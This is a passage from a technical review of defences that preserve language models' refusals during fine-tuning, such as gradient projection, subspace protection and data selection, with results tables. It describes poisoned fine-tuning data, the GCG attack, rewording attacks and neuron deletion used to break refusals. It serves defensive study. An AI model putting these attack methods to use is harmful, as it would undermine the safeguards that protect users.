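The next experiment compared SafeGrad with SafeInstr, which mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, and Lisa, which alternates between the two datasets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 harmful requests.

| Poison ratio | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Lisa | SafeGrad |
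|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 51.0% | 16.7% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.15 | 53.0% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.20 | 54.1% | 32.7% | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 53.8% | 37.5% | 44.5% | 4.2% |

At a poison ratio of 0.05, mixing in safety examples did as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad did better at higher ratios, where its attack success rate stayed almost flat. Its average accuracy on the film reviews was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for plain fine-tuning. Its average attack success rate over the same poison ratios was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

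These results are strong, but the test favours the method in one respect. The poison and the trusted safety examples came from the same enriched version of BeaverTails, a public dataset, and the test requests also came from BeaverTails. GEM's assumption that the stored examples represent the old task therefore held about as well as it could. If a customer uploaded harmful data of a kind missing from the safety examples, its gradient might not conflict with g_safe at all. The experiments also did not measure over-refusal.

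### How much of this is due to the projection?

SafeGrad combines the projection with an added safety gradient and a new safety loss. The usual loss raises the probability of each token in the stored refusals. On the safety examples, SafeGrad instead minimises the KL divergence between the original aligned model's output probabilities and those of the model being trained. This gives the model a target probability for every possible next token, including those to which the aligned model gave a low probability.

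The KL loss matters a great deal when safety examples are scarce. At a poison ratio of 0.1 and with only ten safety examples, ASR was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the usual loss. Both runs used the projection, so it can't have been enough by itself. A likely reason is that the model soon memorises the ten refusals, so the safety gradient on them nearly vanishes and no longer provides information about how to protect refusals to other requests. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warned that training directly on the stored examples leads to overfitting, which is why GEM uses them only as constraints.

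Near the aligned weights, the KL loss behaves like EWC's penalty with the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal. At the first step, the two models are identical, so the KL gradient is zero and that update has no protection.

Yi and colleagues did not test SafeGrad without the projection, so the projection's effect has to be estimated from other comparisons. At a poison ratio of 0.2, the attack success rate (ASR) was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the usual loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. The 21-point difference between the first two reflects both the projection and the greater weight SafeGrad gave to safety examples. SafeInstr's 100 safety examples made up only about an eleventh of the mixed data, whereas SafeGrad drew a batch of safety examples at every step and added that batch's gradient at full weight.

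Raising SafeGrad's KL loss weight ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered ASR only from 4.4% to 3.4% and reduced task accuracy by about one point. The projection may already have supplied any extra weight needed, or even a small weight on the KL loss may be enough. A run with the KL loss at ρ = 1 and no projection would show which explanation is right.

The KL loss also accounts for much of SafeGrad's GPU use, because it needs a second copy of the model. Measured as GPU memory multiplied by time, SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much as plain fine-tuning with the KL loss and twice as much with the usual loss. Lisa used 2.5 times as much. For a provider short of computing power, SafeGrad with the usual loss was a better choice than Lisa because it was safer and used less GPU memory-time.

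### Choosing at random which gradient to change

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their method without projection. The method finds the neurons that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, switches them off during part of the training, and trains the model to refuse without them. This spreads refusal over more of the network, so an attacker can't disable it by deleting a few neurons. The customer's fine-tuning data were harmless, and the attacks came afterwards.

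When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other, so that the same objective's gradient isn't changed every time. The table shows the effect of this step when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews. The middle columns give the attack success rate (ASR) under five ways of rewording harmful requests to get past refusals, and under an attack that deletes neurons.

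| Version | Reworded requests | Deleted neurons | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 10–15% | 80% | 59% |
| Both gradients projected | 6–17% | 22% | 66% |
| One projected, chosen at random | 0–1% | 4% | 92% |

Without projection, the model barely learned the customer's task. Its accuracy was close to what guessing between the two labels would achieve, which is about half. In this case, projection mattered at least as much for usefulness as for safety.

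The middle row is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues say projecting both gradients shrinks the update unnecessarily. But the strongest average conflict in the SafeGrad experiments was a cosine of −0.16, and at that level projection shortens a gradient by only about 1%. Either the conflicts in NeuronGuard were much stronger, which is possible given its demanding safety objective, or something else differed between the runs.

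Choosing at random which gradient to change also gives up SafeGrad's first-order protection on about half of the conflicting steps. If the customer's gradient in the earlier example were four times as long, it would be (4, −8). When NeuronGuard changes the safety gradient, (1, 1) then becomes (1.2, 0.6), and the combined update is (5.2, −7.4). The dot product of this update with the original safety gradient is −2.2, so the step raises the safety loss. This may be acceptable with harmless data, when later steps can undo the increase. With poisoned data, which Gao and colleagues did not test, NeuronGuard would change the safety gradient instead of the attacker's in about half of the conflicts.

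### Refusals weaken even without much conflict

The main objection to gradient surgery comes from SafeGrad's measurements. On clean data, the average cosine between the fine-tuning and safety gradients was 0.02, so on average there was no opposing part to remove. Yet fine-tuning on clean data often weakens refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca and Dolly, which suggests that conflict between the gradients isn't the whole cause.

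An average can hide differences between training steps and between weights. Gao and colleagues saw conflict in a large fraction of steps while fine-tuning on harmless film reviews, although they used a different safety loss. Bach and colleagues compared gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, and they warn that cosines in very high dimensions tend to be near zero even when a real relationship exists. In one part of a small Qwen model, the average cosine for examples with large gradients was 0.029, but it rose to 0.119 when they counted only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most.

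Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the objection more directly by choosing harmless examples with as little conflict as possible. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 6.2% for the original model and zero for the other two. They then trained every weight on 100 Alpaca examples, which they either picked at random or selected as the least conflicting according to one of two ranking methods from earlier research.

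| Model | Random 100 | Least conflicting, method 1 | Least conflicting, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every model trained on the least conflicting examples still had an attack success rate above 52%. Avoiding conflict lowered the rate in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how badly refusals collapse but isn't necessary for the collapse, which seems right. Their stronger claim, that low-conflict and random examples do comparable damage, fits the results for the second method better than those for the first.

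The test is limited evidence against projection. Method 1 ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble one from openly harmful data, rather than comparing them with a safety gradient, so an example can rank low and still interfere with refusals. It also ranks them before fine-tuning, whereas SafeGrad checks for conflicts at every step and would catch those that appear later.

The training was also harsh. A comparable run on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, which Yi and colleagues used, the same number of examples left ASR at 2.4% and MMLU almost unchanged. Gradient conflict might explain more of the damage in this gentler training, but Guo and colleagues did not repeat the selection test with LoRA.

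Curvature could explain how refusals weaken even when the fine-tuning gradient doesn't oppose the safety gradient. A well-aligned model is close to a minimum of its safety loss, where the safety gradient is nearly zero. To first order, a small step in any direction therefore barely changes the safety loss, and any damage comes from the second-order term, which the conflict test ignores. The safety gradient becomes large enough to reveal a conflict only after the model has moved away from the minimum.

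SafeGrad may still protect refusals on clean data, because it adds the safety gradient whether or not it conflicts with the fine-tuning gradient. On such data, it would work as replay, and the projection would contribute little.

### Choosing examples instead of changing gradients

Gradients can also help a provider decide which customer examples to use. Bach and colleagues go by the size of each example's gradient. From each batch they discard examples with unusually high or low loss, then train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. They fine-tuned models on four harmless datasets in a row and averaged ASR over the four stages:

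| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Median-gradient fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the benefit, but less than half, comes from training on less data, as the run on a random fifth of the examples shows. The method takes 51% more computation than standard fine-tuning. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients gave an even lower attack success rate, between 3.0% and 13.3%, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

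The second-order formula suggests one reason why this works. Doubling the length of an update quadruples the curvature term, so a few examples with very large gradients could do much of the damage. But clipping, which caps the length of the gradient and keeps all the examples, barely helped: ASR on Qwen2.5 was 31.2%. Bach and colleagues take this to mean that the particular examples matter as well as the size of the step. (AdamW may also have blunted the clipping, since it largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the gradient.)

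The examples with the largest gradients in the Dolly dataset were mostly classification and short factual questions. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the group with mid-sized gradients. A chat model would normally answer at length, so training it to reply briefly forces a large change. Filtering out these examples is less attractive for a customer who wants short answers.

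Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, select training examples by the direction of their gradients instead of the size. They average the gradients of 300 to 500 general examples, such as maths problems and factual questions, and prefer customer examples whose gradients are at right angles to this average. They also replay general examples that conflict with the new training. To save computation, they use a small model from the same family to select examples for the large one. For Qwen3-8B, this increased computation by 8%, compared with 1,400% when the gradients were computed on the large model itself, and average general performance was nearly the same (72.1% and 72.3%).

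Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.2% on school maths after training on a selected tenth of the medical, legal and financial data, 50.5% after training on a random tenth, and 45.1% after training on all of it. Its average score in the three specialist fields was 57.9% with the selected tenth, 47.9% with the random tenth, and 61.6% with the full data.

Zhang and colleagues did not test refusals. A provider could replace their general examples with safety examples, but their score, 1 − |cos|, might be a poor filter. SafeGrad's clean data would score 0.98, and its wholly harmful data would still score 0.84. Because the score uses the absolute value, it would also penalise examples that strengthen refusals as heavily as those that weaken them. GEM's one-sided rule would let the helpful examples through.

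## Can training be confined to directions that leave safety alone?

Gradient surgery acts only when the customer's gradient opposes the safety gradient, and on harmless data the two barely conflict on average. Subspace projection has no such test. Before fine-tuning, the provider finds a set of directions in which small weight changes would alter the model's answers to safety requests. It then removes those directions from every update. If the columns of V are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, training replaces the customer's gradient g with

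g̃ = g − VVᵀg.

Suppose a model has two weights and the protected direction is (1, 0). Projection turns a gradient of (−0.5, 2) into (0, 2), and SafeGrad would do the same if the safety gradient pointed along (1, 0). Projection also turns (0.5, 2) into (0, 2), but SafeGrad would leave that gradient unchanged because the step would lower the safety loss. Projection therefore discards some updates that would have strengthened refusals, but it still works when the safety gradient is close to zero, as it should be in a well-aligned model.

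### Storing directions instead of examples

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, stored gradients from old tasks and kept every later update orthogonal to them. Their method, OGD, uses gradients of the network's output scores rather than of the loss. The loss gradient, like EWC's Fisher values, nearly vanishes once the network is right and confident, so OGD might suit confident refusals better. However, its experiments used only handwritten digits.

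The table shows accuracy on the first of five tasks after a network had learned all five in sequence.

| Tasks | Plain training | EWC | A-GEM | OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 60.6% | 64.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| Digits rotated by 0° to 40° | 62.9% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Two new digits per task | 88.2% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |

OGD computes its gradients at the old weights, so they become less accurate as training changes the weights. OGD performed worse at high learning rates, and every method tested failed when the tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees. Storage is the bigger obstacle for language models. One gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing 200 gradients, as OGD did for its digit networks, would take 2.8 terabytes.

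O-LoRA avoids this by using old LoRA corrections as a stand-in for old gradients. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each task its own correction, froze the earlier ones, and penalised overlap between the new correction's columns and the old ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of BᵢᵀBₜ, where Bᵢ and Bₜ hold the columns for tasks i and t, and it is zero when the two sets of columns are at right angles. On short sequences of text-classification tasks, average accuracy was 75.8% with O-LoRA, 50.3% with EWC and 43.7% with a single LoRA correction trained on the tasks in turn. Training on all the tasks together gave 80.0%.

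O-LoRA protects only what the model learned through an earlier LoRA correction. A vendor's safety training is part of the original weights, so O-LoRA has no record of which directions that training used.

### How SafeAnchor works

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses projection to preserve refusals in a model that learns several fields in a row, such as medicine, law and code. It starts with 500 examples from BeaverTails, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each LoRA layer, it computes the Fisher matrix of these answers and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas EWC keeps only the matrix's diagonal. These eigenvectors are the combined weight changes that affect the answers most. In a layer with 131,072 LoRA weights, about eight eigenvectors account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

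This solves EWC's problem with weights that act together, but probably not its problem with confident refusals. As a result, the harmless examples may determine most of the eight directions.

During training, SafeAnchor projects the customer's gradient away from these directions, then adds back a share α of what it removed:

α = max(0, 1 − ½ tr F),

where tr F is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues. A layer with a sum of 2 or more gets the full projection. A layer with a sum of 0.4 gets back 80% of the removed part, on the grounds that it matters less for safety.

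Like SafeGrad, SafeAnchor also adds a KL penalty on the safety examples, and it does not project the penalty's gradient. The penalty compares the model with its state at the end of the previous round rather than with the original aligned model, so it does not restore refusals lost in earlier rounds.

After each round, SafeAnchor checks refusals on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of its starting value, as it did in only 3 of 15 rounds, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task's data. It then computes new eigenvectors on the updated model, merges them with the old ones and keeps the strongest combined directions for the next round. The whole procedure took about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA.

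### Three rounds, then five

In the main test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. The safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and 100 minus the bias score on BBQ. The task score combines results from tests of the three fields. Vaccine prepares the model before fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA adjusts the LoRA correction afterwards.

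| Method | Safety score | Task score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Vaccine | 58.9 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

SafeAnchor kept 93% of the original safety score and came within 1.3 points of plain LoRA on the tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct started with a safety score of 88.7, and after fine-tuning it scored 82.6 with SafeAnchor, 63.8 with SafeGrad and 39.2 with plain LoRA.

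Guo, Wu and Yiu then added rounds on finance and science for four of the methods. The table gives the safety score on Llama-2 after each round.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

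SafeGrad was less than 6 points behind SafeAnchor after one round of fine-tuning and 27 points behind after five, so a single-round test would have missed most of the gap. SafeAnchor still lost about 2 points per round, with no sign of levelling off. The order of the fields mattered little. Across all six orders of medicine, law and code, SafeAnchor's final score ranged from 83.9 to 85.2, and plain LoRA's from 40.5 to 44.9.

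An ablation added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection in every layer | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With replay (complete method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Complete method, directions estimated only once | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection accounts for most of the improvement. Relaxing it raised both the safety and task scores, which is odd because relaxing it lets more of the gradient from the customer's data into the protected directions.

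Estimating the directions only once made the result 5.1 points worse. One reason may be that LoRA starts with B at zero. This makes the gradient for A zero too, so an estimate made before training would contain only directions in B.

The safety score is the weakest part of this evidence. It averages three components, and plain LoRA lowered it by 47.8 points, so the components fell by about 143 points in total. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, so the model must also have become less truthful or more biased. The score therefore doesn't show how many refusals each method preserved. The five-round table is also suspicious, because SafeAnchor's task score is exactly 61.4 after each of the first three rounds, even though the model had not yet been trained on law or code after the first.

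A separate test measured only refusals. It used a shortened version of the GCG attack, which adds computer-optimised strings of text to harmful requests to get past refusals. Models trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for plain LoRA. This supports the ranking, but all the results come from a single preprint that tested two 7-billion-parameter models, used harmless training data and did not measure over-refusal.

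### Protecting general ability while training safety

Other researchers have instead used projection to protect a model's general ability from safety training, which often makes models worse at ordinary tasks. They project the safety gradient away from the directions that matter for general ability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with just two protected directions in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones, and 100 to 200 examples of each are enough. The table shows its effect on two chat models trained on supervised safety examples and then on preferences. Higher scores are better on every test.

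| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before → plain → OGPSA | Llama-3.1-8B: before → plain → OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 → 51.9 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 43.3 → 57.7 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 → 0.5 → 3.0 | 1.9 → 0.3 → 3.3 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8 → 95.5 → 97.1 | 56.6 → 99.9 → 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0 → 65.8 → 63.6 | 15.8 → 59.4 → 45.8 |

On Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions with little loss of safety. On Llama, it recovered about 60% of the lost ability, and safety fell by a fair amount. The paper's headline figure, an average gain over the original model, rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. That figure averages relative changes, so a small change in a tiny score can raise it a lot. The rise from 0.5% to 3.0% on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained on Qwen.

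OGPSA also needed to recompute its directions during training. In preference training on Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.35% when the method recomputed them every five steps and 1.50% when it never did. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data.

NSPO protects a layer's outputs instead of a loss. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran 1,000 general examples through the model and collected the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K. They then restricted safety training to weight changes Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that

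(W + Δ)K = WK.

The layer's output on those inputs stays the same no matter how large Δ becomes, whereas OGD's protection holds only for small steps. In practice, the inputs vary at least slightly in every direction, so NSPO allows updates in directions where they vary very little.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning with NSPO lowered the attack success rate from 7.5% to 0.2% on HarmBench and from 34.2% to 16.8% on SORRY-Bench. Accuracy on school maths hardly changed (75.4% before, 76.4% after), whereas preference training on the same kind of safety labels, without projection, reduced accuracy to 62.6%. The main results don't include over-refusal, so some of the drop in attack success could come from the model refusing too readily.

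*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses projection to keep safety training from pushing a model towards refusing harmless requests. For harmless requests that models tend to refuse, it removes the part of the gradient that lies in a low-rank "refusal subspace".

### Will the free directions run out?

Each protected direction leaves less room for learning. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety got worse, because fewer directions remained for safety training. O-LoRA has a hard limit of 256 rank-16 corrections in a layer with 4,096 outputs, because no more than that can be at right angles to one another.

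SafeAnchor is less exposed to this problem because it protects only safety, not the earlier tasks. Its merging step also discards weaker directions, and the number of protected directions stayed at about eight per layer over three rounds. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that a longer sequence could still use up the space, though they saw no sign of this after five rounds.

In the ablation, full projection lowered the task score by 4.4 points even though it blocked only about eight of 131,072 directions. Eight random directions would contain about 0.006% of a gradient's squared length, so blocking them should make no difference. The blocked directions must therefore be unusually useful for medicine, law and code. When SafeAnchor protected more directions, by keeping enough eigenvectors to cover 95% of the total instead of 90%, the safety score rose by 0.7 points but the task score fell by 1.6.

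### Does safety have directions of its own?

If the directions that matter for refusals also matter for everything else, projection can't protect refusals without holding back everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's and took the largest directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Safe LoRA uses the same difference, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), but it projects updates onto the subspace. SafeAnchor projects updates away from its own safety subspace.

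Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the maths change. The candidate subspace contained about the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of the same size. But the part inside it affected behaviour more than an equally large random part did, for maths as well as for harm. They conclude that these directions have a strong effect on behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

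Their results differ more between harm and maths than that conclusion suggests. On Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the top half of the candidate directions preserved 52% of that rise, compared with 25% for random directions. For maths, the figures were about 60% and 50%. The candidate directions preserved more than random ones in both cases, but the gap was larger for harm.

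The second experiment more closely resembles a fine-tuning service that receives poisoned data. The team trained on a mix of one-fifth harmful data and four-fifths maths, and removed the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. They report that harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, and that maths accuracy fell faster than when they used random directions. The numbers are hard to check because the table's caption describes keeping the part inside the subspace instead of removing it.

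Next, the team looked for a safety subspace in the weight changes from different kinds of training. Alignment and harmful training push refusals in opposite directions, so if safety had its own region of weight space, their weight changes should overlap there more than those of other pairs. This pair did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the changes from maths training and harmful training usually overlapped most. In a last experiment, the team compared the models' internal states. The states produced by two collections of harmful requests were not always more similar to each other than to those produced by maths questions.

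Other researchers have found a single direction in a model's internal states that switches refusal on or off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this result but argue that it shows how to control one particular model at one moment. They say it doesn't establish that a stable subspace exists that affects only safety and survives fine-tuning.

### How far projection can answer the objection

Guo, Wu and Yiu don't cite this work, but their results suggest a reply. SafeAnchor finds its directions from gradients on safety examples, whereas the difference between aligned and unaligned weights also includes everything the model learned about following instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their tests on models they had trained only on safe answers. But that training worked poorly, leaving their Llama-2-7B with a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 1.74 for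 Meta's chat model and 4.27 for the unaligned one. The directions their model learned may therefore reveal little about refusals.

SafeAnchor's directions were also fairly stable. The average cosine similarity between the sets before the first round and after the third was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random sets. Some of this similarity is expected because each new set includes directions from the old one.

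Projection may not need a perfectly separate subspace. Plain LoRA gained 24.5 points on the tasks and lost 47.8 on safety. Full projection recovered three-quarters of the safety loss and gave up 4.4 points of the task gain, less than a fifth. The lost points confirm that the directions overlap, but the result is still better than the proportional trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues describe. Unless the composite score is badly misleading, partial separation is enough to be useful when the data are harmless.

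SafeAnchor has no results on poisoned data, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests SaLoRA, an earlier method that tries to preserve the model's internal states on safety requests. A small Llama model refused 82% of the test requests before harmless fine-tuning and 99% after harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA. But when 5% of the training data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, the attack success rate (ASR) with SaLoRA was 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 94% to 96% for plain LoRA.

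## Does curvature defeat orthogonal updates, and would flatter training help?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that projection protects refusals only for a while. Fine-tuning can start orthogonal to all the sensitive directions and still drift into them, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path. The argument works fairly well for ordinary fine-tuning, but it applies to projection much less than the paper claims.

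### Three conditions and a fourth power

On average, a random direction in a space of n weights has only d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. If safety depended on a few directions and fine-tuning moved the weights at random, refusals would barely change. Real fine-tuning does far more damage, and the paper examines how the gradient changes during training to explain why.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, F the Fisher matrix for safety, and P the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, all evaluated at the aligned weights θ*:

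1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The d leading eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The first step looks safe, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds, with ‖F^½ P∇g g‖ ≥ γ. Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, so ∇g g describes how the gradient changes when the weights move along it.

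The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps. Training time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and for small t

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g.

Condition 2 makes the first term nearly zero along the sensitive directions, but condition 3 makes the second term grow at least as fast as γt²/2 (in units weighted by F). The safety loss is roughly quadratic near the aligned weights, so it grows with the square of this drift, about γ²t⁴/8.

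### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −x − kxy and the safety loss is ½λy², so only y matters for refusals. Gradient descent follows

dx/dt = 1 + ky and dy/dt = kx.

At the start, dy/dt is zero and the first step is exactly orthogonal to y. But that step increases x, and once x is positive the fine-tuning loss pulls on y as well. For small t, x ≈ t and y ≈ kt²/2, so the safety loss is

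½λ(kt²/2)² = λk²t⁴/8.

With k = 0.5 and λ = 100, the growth looks like this:

| Training time t | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Doubling the time t multiplies the safety loss by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling t would have multiplied the loss by only 4. The paper suggests that this steeper growth explains why refusals seem to hold for a while and then collapse suddenly.

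The example is simpler than the general case because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. For other losses, the proof leaves an error term of order t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times as large as t⁴, so the fourth-power law doesn't strictly follow in early training, where the paper states it.

The example doesn't support the paper's further claim that the drift is invisible to all existing defences. With steps of 0.1, the weights are at (0.2, 0.005) after two steps. The safety gradient there is (0, 0.5), and the fine-tuning gradient is about (−1, −0.1). Their dot product is negative, so SafeGrad would detect a conflict at the third step and remove the y component of the fine-tuning gradient.

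### What happens if training projects every step

The theorem describes training without any projection. If the provider instead removes the y part of every gradient, dy/dt is always zero, so y and the safety loss both stay at zero, however strong the curvature. The model still learns, though a little less. At t = 0.8, the fine-tuning loss has fallen by 0.80 with projection and by 0.89 without it.

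The same holds for any number of weights. If no update has a component along a fixed set of directions, the total change has none either. This assumes plain gradient descent, since AdamW can undo a projection. Condition 3 is therefore a problem only for a provider who checks the first gradient and then trains freely, not for one who projects at every step.

A case against continuous projection has to rest instead on the sensitive directions rotating as the weights change. The paper says that projection fails unless the provider keeps updating the directions, but its appendix on rotation doesn't show this, and it never analyses projected training. The appendix assumes that F changes smoothly, uses a standard bound on how far the eigenvectors can turn, and returns to unprojected training. There, rotation subtracts ρt² from the drift of γt²/2, so it can only weaken the guaranteed damage. The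 paper requires γ > ρ for the fourth-power law to survive, but the condition that follows from its own inequality is γ > 2ρ.

Rotation could still defeat a fixed projection, and a small change to the example shows how. Replace the safety loss with

½λ(y − ½bx²)²,

which is zero along a curved valley, y = ½bx². At the starting point, the sensitive direction is still y. Further along the valley it tilts to (−bx, 1). The fine-tuning loss is the same as before.

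| Training | Safety loss at small t |
|---|---|
| No projection | λ(k − b)²t⁴/8 |
| Remove y at every step | λb²t⁴/8 |
| Remove the current sensitive direction at every step | 0 |

The safety loss again follows a fourth power, this time because of rotation. If b equals k, unprojected training follows the valley and does no harm, while the fixed projection keeps the model on a straight line as the valley curves away. A fixed projection does worse than none whenever b is positive and more than half of k. Re-estimating the direction helps a great deal, even if the provider does it only occasionally. Five estimates at equal intervals leave the model a fifth as far from the valley as one estimate at the start, which makes the safety loss 25 times smaller.

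### Do the sensitive directions rotate?

Nobody seems to have measured the rotation directly in a way that settles this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. SafeAnchor's safety score was 5 points higher when it re-estimated its subspace between rounds, which fits the valley example. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety Fisher eigenvalue in one part of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer grew to 11.2 times its original size, while the middle layers became flatter. Importance estimates clearly go out of date, but these are changes in size, which could happen without any change in direction.

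*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), by contrast, reports that the loss landscape for harmful content largely keeps its shape through fine-tuning, with correlations above 0.77 in every model tested. If the sensitive directions are about as stable as this suggests, a fixed projection might remain effective for quite a long time.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed projection of the weight gradient had no effect on a different failure, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across many unrelated topics. Removing the same subspace from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning prevented the problem, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate of bad behaviour at 27.5%. Rotation may explain why the gradient projection failed, but a simpler possibility is that the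 subspace came from internal states and may not correspond to the weight changes that matter.

### What the experiments measured

To test its theory, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
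|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School maths, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
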